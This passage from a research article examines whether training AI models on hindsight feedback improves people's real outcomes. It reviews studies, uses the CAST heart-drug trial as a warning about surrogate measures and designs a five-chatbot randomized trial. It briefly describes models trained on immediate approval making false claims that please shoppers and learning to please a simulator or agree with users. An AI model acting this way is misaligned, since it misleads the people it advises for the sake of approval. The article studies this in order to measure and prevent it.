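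Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on about 14,000 real conversations chosen for signs of feedback. Their 8-billion-parameter model improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, where another model judges which answer is better, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions. A smaller model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. When trained on unfiltered conversations, the larger model gained less and lost 0.6 points on the hard prompts.

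None of these tests measures what happened to the people in the conversations. Whether their messages count as hindsight feedback in the RLHS sense depends on what these people had seen when they wrote the messages.

| What the assistant learns from | Example | Has the user seen the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Next message before acting | "Great, I'll buy that one" | No |
| Next message after trying the help | "Your code crashes" | Partly |
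| Judgment after a simulated decision | The set turns out not to be 8K | Yes, a simulated one |
| Judgment after a real decision | The landlord has returned the deposit | Yes |

The first kind of message still reflects immediate approval, and a false claim can make it more positive just as easily as it can earn a thumbs-up. Kongsilp's customer-service experiment went wrong in this way. A model scored each attempt based on the customer's first and last messages and whether the customer had ended the conversation, so it could count an attempt as a success when the customer's thanks were misplaced.

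A user's report that code crashes is much more useful, because the user has run the code. Even then, the user can report only what has happened so far, and code that runs today may give wrong answers on next month's data.

Two related methods have the same limit because they learn from users' replies, which may not show whether the assistant helped. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains models on users' comments in real conversations, together with their longer conversation history. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) trains an assistant to predict how the user will reply to a draft, so that it can revise the draft before sending it. For drafts the user never saw, a simulated user supplies the reply. An assistant could become very good at predicting that a shopper will agree to buy a television without learning anything about the television itself.

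"Hindsight" has other meanings too. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), hindsight feedback describes where a simulated user behaved differently from the real one. That could make simulators like the one in RLHS more realistic, but it doesn't show whether advice helped. *RELACE* (2026) gives a model the final result of a task to work out which earlier actions deserve credit. *ReLiveGym* (2026) is closer to the meaning used here, because its agents make commitments and later learn how events in the world turned out. However, those outcomes concern the agents' own commitments rather than decisions that people made on their advice.

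Learning from next messages may be most useful for matters of style, where the user can judge the result immediately. In a simulation by Kleine Buening and colleagues, a model adapted to a user who liked short, casual answers. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred its answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time, although the same model served as both judge and user. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method doesn't distinguish good influences from bad ones, so users could also teach a model to be evasive or misleading. If a user's messages reward agreement instead of brevity, the model might learn just as quickly to agree.

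## What would show that hindsight feedback improves real outcomes

In the marketplace study by Liang and colleagues, people made better purchases with the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback, but the purchases were imaginary. A developer who wants to use the method for real shoppers, or for people in debt, needs stronger evidence.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

The claim that hindsight feedback improves real outcomes combines four smaller ones.

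| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Ratings are more accurate when raters have seen the outcome | Ratings of the same answers with and without the outcome, checked against a separate measure of benefit |
| Training on these ratings changes the model | Copies of one model trained on each kind of rating and tested on new prompts |
| The change improves people's results | Random assignment of people to the models, with their results measured later |
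| The improvement comes from hindsight | Comparison models whose training used similar information or effort, but no hindsight |

To test accuracy, researchers could ask raters to choose between two answers, first showing a random half of them how each answer turned out. They could then compare how often each half picks the answer that left people better off. The measure of benefit must differ from the outcome that raters see, or hindsight ratings will look accurate almost by definition.

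Liang and colleagues' theory gives a reason to expect hindsight ratings to be more accurate, but only an experiment can show how closely real raters fit its assumptions.

It is much easier to show that training changes the model than that it improves real outcomes. On the trustworthiness benchmark TrustLLM, the hindsight-trained Llama 3 chatbot averaged 50% accuracy in the tests for made-up content, compared with 44% for the original model and 43% after training on immediate feedback. The chatbot had therefore changed outside shopping too, but nobody in these tests acted on its answers, so they could not measure outcomes.

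A better model may not improve anyone's results if people ignore its advice. People could benefit from hindsight training even if hindsight ratings are no more accurate than immediate ones. For example, if the ratings are just noisier, they may push the model less strongly towards pleasing falsehoods.

The marketplace study can't show whether hindsight caused the improvement, because feedback from raters who got the same product facts right after the conversation might have trained an equally good chatbot.

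### From the training simulator to the field

Researchers can test a hindsight-trained model in five settings. The table starts with the one furthest from real outcomes.

| Test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The simulator used in training | Whether the model learned to please this simulator instead of helping people |
| A separate simulator | Whether real people behave like simulated ones |
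| People responding to written scenarios | Whether they would act the same way with something to lose |
| Choices with real stakes | Whether the benefit lasts, and whether people who seek out such help would also benefit |
| A field trial with measured outcomes | Whether the result holds for other models, subjects and longer periods |

Testing in the training simulator gives the weakest evidence because the simulator's errors can affect both the training and the test. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) shows how a simulator can become inaccurate. A language model that had accurately predicted the outcomes of actions such as a push was trained with Bradley-Terry on a truthful judge's preferences. It then gave 33 to 43 percentage points of its probability to outcomes that never occur, compared with at most 1.4 points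 when it learned from outcomes instead.

This matters if developers use an assistant as its own simulator, as Liang and colleagues did in one test, because developers may already have trained that assistant on preferences. The experiment used a fixed list of possible outcomes, so we don't know whether simulations of a career or a marriage would have the same problem.

A separate simulator, preferably from another developer, removes some of the shared mistakes, but it can still misrepresent people, as the simulated patients in Bean and colleagues' medical trial did. The marketplace study gave real people written scenarios. A test with real stakes could let people spend their own money or keep what they choose, if the amounts are large enough to matter to them.

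The ranking assumes that researchers do each test equally well. A field trial that loses half of its participants can be less informative than a careful experiment with written scenarios. Researchers can also use the weaker tests to find failures at low cost. For example, if hindsight training doesn't help simulated shoppers, researchers have little reason to try it on real ones.

### Heart drugs that improved the wrong measure

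Medical researchers have tested many treatments using markers, measurements that stand in for the results patients care about. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are at higher risk of sudden death. Some drugs suppress these beats, so doctors had good reason to hope the drugs would save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this hope. *Preliminary report* (1989) reports that investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and found one that worked for each of 1,727 patients, meaning it suppressed their extra beats. They then randomly assigned these patients to their effective drug or a placebo. Over an average of 10 months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 in the matching placebo group (3.0%), or about one extra death for every 22 people treated. The investigators stopped this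 part of the trial.

The drugs had at first worked for every patient in the comparison, judged by the marker. Existing data had not settled the question either. According to *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990), drug companies had records of more than 3,000 patients on the two drugs, with no indication of such a serious effect. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, however, reports that early safety data had linked flecainide to dangerous heart rhythms, especially in people with heart disease. Because heart patients can die with or without a drug, extra deaths are hard to recognize without a placebo group. A developer with millions of thumbs-up ratings but no comparison group has the same difficulty recognizing harm.

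The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that the investigators changed the rules to recruit patients at greater risk of serious rhythm problems. They stopped this part of the trial too, because more patients taking the drug died.

Hindsight ratings are also a marker of benefit. A shopper who has plugged in his television knows more than one who has just finished talking to the chatbot, but neither knows whether the set will last. Training on hindsight ratings could therefore improve the ratings without improving the result. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, advise researchers who rely on a marker to consider also measuring the outcome it stands for. They warn that trials based on markers tend to be smaller and shorter,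 and so often provide little information about harm.

CAST does not show that markers usually mislead. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the trial's result to kinds of heart disease it did not cover. Similarly, a trial of shopping advice would be weak evidence about medical advice. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses the philosopher Holman's view that the CAST case is an example of massive bias from commercial sponsorship. The risk of such bias is a good reason for someone other than the developer to run a trial of hindsight feedback.

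### A trial with five chatbots

Suppose researchers recruit people who are about to buy a household appliance with their own money. Everyone first lists what they need. The researchers then randomly assign each person to one of five chatbots, which all start from the same base model and have the same name and interface.

| Chatbot | What raters saw before judging its training answers | What it would mean if hindsight training did better |
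|---|---|---|
| Base model | No further training | Hindsight training adds a benefit, beyond avoiding harm |
| Immediate feedback | The conversation | Hindsight is better than rating at once |
| Fact-checked immediate feedback | The conversation and which claims were true | Hindsight adds something that fact-checking doesn't, for the same money |
| Shuffled hindsight | The conversation, the decision and a result from another conversation | The match between advice and result matters |
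| Hindsight | The conversation, the decision and its result | – |

The fact-checked chatbot should cost as much to train as the hindsight one. If a hindsight comparison costs 20 cents and a fact-checked one costs 50, a budget of $2,000 buys 10,000 hindsight comparisons or 4,000 fact-checked ones. The hindsight chatbot might then do better only because its comparisons are cheaper. That would be useful to a developer, but it wouldn't show that each hindsight rating is more informative. A smaller test with the same number of comparisons for each chatbot could show whether it is.

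The shuffled version keeps the extra step and reading but breaks the link between advice and result. Suppose raters give a false claim a 5 and an honest answer a 3 before seeing the result, and a disappointing result lowers either rating by 3 points. With the real results, only the false claim leads to disappointment, so it falls to 2 while the honest answer stays at 3, and training favours the honest answer. If half of the shuffled results are disappointing, both answers lose 1.5 points on average, and the false claim still scores higher, at 3.5 to 1.5. Researchers should shuffle results only among people who made the same kind of decision, because otherwise a shopper who bought nothing could be assigned a result about a faulty dishwasher.

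These five groups can't show whether any chatbot is better than none. For that, researchers would need a sixth group that shops without one.

#### The outcome and the follow-up

The main outcome should be one that training never used. If simulated shoppers gave feedback in training after learning whether an appliance had the required feature, the trial could measure how well the purchase met the buyer's listed needs six months later. Assessors who don't know which chatbot the buyer used would score this from repair bills and answers to fixed questions.

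Researchers also need to score outcomes for people who buy nothing. In the marketplace study, only buyers could return an item, so a chatbot could have reduced returns by discouraging purchases that people would have been happy with. If researchers compared only the buyers, they would also lose the benefit of random assignment, because the chatbot influences who buys.

Exclusions can cause a similar problem. Liang and colleagues removed people who finished in under 90 seconds or failed to give a reasonable two-sentence explanation of their ratings. A chatbot might affect both, so researchers should base exclusions on information collected before the conversation, as in the second fractions experiment.

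Some people will not answer after six months. If 800 people in a group are missing, researchers could choose 200 of them at random, then telephone them and offer a higher payment. If nearly all 200 respond, their answers show whether the missing people did better or worse than those who answered at first.

Researchers should also test each training method at several strengths, because benefit can rise and then fall as optimization increases, and use separate data to choose each method's main strength. Otherwise, they might compare well-tuned hindsight training with immediate-feedback training that a sensible developer would have stopped earlier. Smaller groups of participants could try a weaker and a stronger version of each.

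#### What to register and report

The researchers should publish their main outcome, comparisons and rule for stopping a harmful version before they begin. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the current general standard for reporting randomized trials, covers registration, later changes to the plan, missing data and harms. It focuses on trials with two groups, so researchers running a five-group trial also need to specify which comparisons will decide the result.

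CONSORT-AI extends the CONSORT guidelines for reporting trials with 14 items for AI. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, ask researchers to state which version of the system they used, whether it changed during the trial and how its output affected decisions. They also ask for an analysis of its errors, or a reason for not doing one. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* reviewed 65 trials published since then. The median trial met 90% of the requirements, but many did not report which version of the system they used.

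The newer CHART guideline for chatbots that give health advice stresses reporting the exact model and prompts and keeping the responses. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* notes that one chatbot name can refer to different models over time. Without the version and the saved responses, readers can't tell which model helped people. These standards make weaknesses easier to see, but a study that follows them can still measure the wrong outcome.

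### How many people the trial needs

Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the two-sided 5% level. For an average score, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Detecting an effect of *d* = 0.10 requires about 1,570 people per group. If 20% drop out, the researchers need to recruit about 1,960 per group (1,570 / 0.80), or 9,800 in all. An effect this small would put about 54% of the better group above the other group's average, which could still matter for an assistant with millions of users.

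For a yes-or-no outcome such as regret, the formula uses the two rates. To detect a fall from 10% to 8%:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200

With 20% dropout, that becomes about 4,000 per group, or 20,000 people in all. Detecting a difference in regret as large as the one in the marketplace study would take only about 20 people per group. Differences in real use will probably be much smaller, because people can read product pages and most assistants make false claims far less often than the chatbot trained on immediate feedback did.

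These figures apply to a single comparison. To support all four claims, the hindsight-trained chatbot should beat each of the other four. If its true advantage over each is *d* = 0.10, a trial with 1,570 people per group has about a 56% chance of detecting all four differences. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 2,300 per group, before allowing for dropout. The advantage over fact-checking may well be smaller than the advantage over immediate feedback, and detecting an advantage of 0.05 in that comparison alone would take about 6,300 per group.

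Recruiting more people doesn't show how much the result depends on the particular training run tested. Suppose repeated runs of the same method differ in their effect on people by a standard deviation of 0.05. With 1,570 people per group and one run per method, the chance of detecting an average advantage of 0.10 falls from 80% to about 24%. Spreading the same people across five runs per method raises it to only about 55%, and twenty runs raise it to about 73%. Researchers who want to draw conclusions about a method should therefore spend part of their budget on more training runs.

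### Is this too slow for AI?

A developer could reasonably object that it will have replaced the model before a six-month trial ends. Evidence about AI does go out of date quickly, as METR's estimate of the slowdown among programmers did. But the trial tests a way of training, and developers may use it on many models. They can match the evidence to the decision:

- **For every new model:** test it in the training simulator and a separate one, which takes days.
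- **For models that pass:** test written scenarios with about 400 people per group, which is enough to detect an effect of 0.20 within a few weeks.
- **Before wide use:** test choices with real stakes over a month or two.
- **For the method:** run a field trial on a few models, and repeat it if the subject, the simulator or the strength of optimization changes substantially.

Repeating the test on several base models can partly make up for the weakness of any single test. If hindsight and immediate-feedback training were equally good, the chance that the same method would win on all eight independent models would be 1 in 128. The models should come from different developers, since eight versions of one model may share the same faults.

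Developers could eventually rely more on the quick tests if these predict the results of the slow ones. To find out, researchers would compare the gain in written scenarios with the gain after six months across many models and training methods. It isn't enough to show that people who do well in one also do well in the other. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), extra heartbeats predicted which patients would die, but suppressing them with the trial's drugs did not save lives.

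A company can release some versions before the field trial ends, provided they passed the earlier tests. It can randomly assign consenting users to the new version or the older one, and stop if the new one does harm. Similarly, the heart drug flecainide was already on the American market when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began, though for a different rhythm disorder from the one the trial studied.

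Assistants that keep learning from their users are harder to test. CONSORT-AI did not cover such systems because healthcare had no tangible examples of them at the time. For now, researchers would have to freeze the assistant during each trial and test any updated version separately.

### Results that would count against hindsight feedback

Before the trial, researchers should state the smallest benefit that would make hindsight training worthwhile. Suppose they choose *d* = 0.10. If they find no difference between hindsight and immediate feedback with 1,570 people per group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.07, which rules out a worthwhile benefit on that outcome. With 100 people per group, it runs from about −0.28 to 0.28, so the same finding would not rule out a worthwhile benefit.

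Other results would count against particular parts of the case:

- Raters who see the outcome are no better at picking the answer that benefits people more.
- Shuffled hindsight does as well as true hindsight, so the benefit comes from the procedure or from noisier ratings.
- Fact-checked immediate ratings do as well for the same money.
- The advantage disappears or reverses under stronger optimization.
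- People do better on the outcome that training revealed but worse on one that it didn't.

Harm on an outcome not revealed during training would be the most serious of these, because it would repeat what happened with the heart drugs. A hindsight-trained chatbot might learn to recommend appliances that have every required feature but break after a year. Raters who saw only the first few weeks would still give it excellent ratings.

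A good result for fact-checking would be less damaging to the case for hindsight feedback. Developers would have no reason to simulate outcomes for advice about televisions, since they can look up the resolution. They might still need hindsight for career advice, where there is often no fact to look up when the conversation ends.
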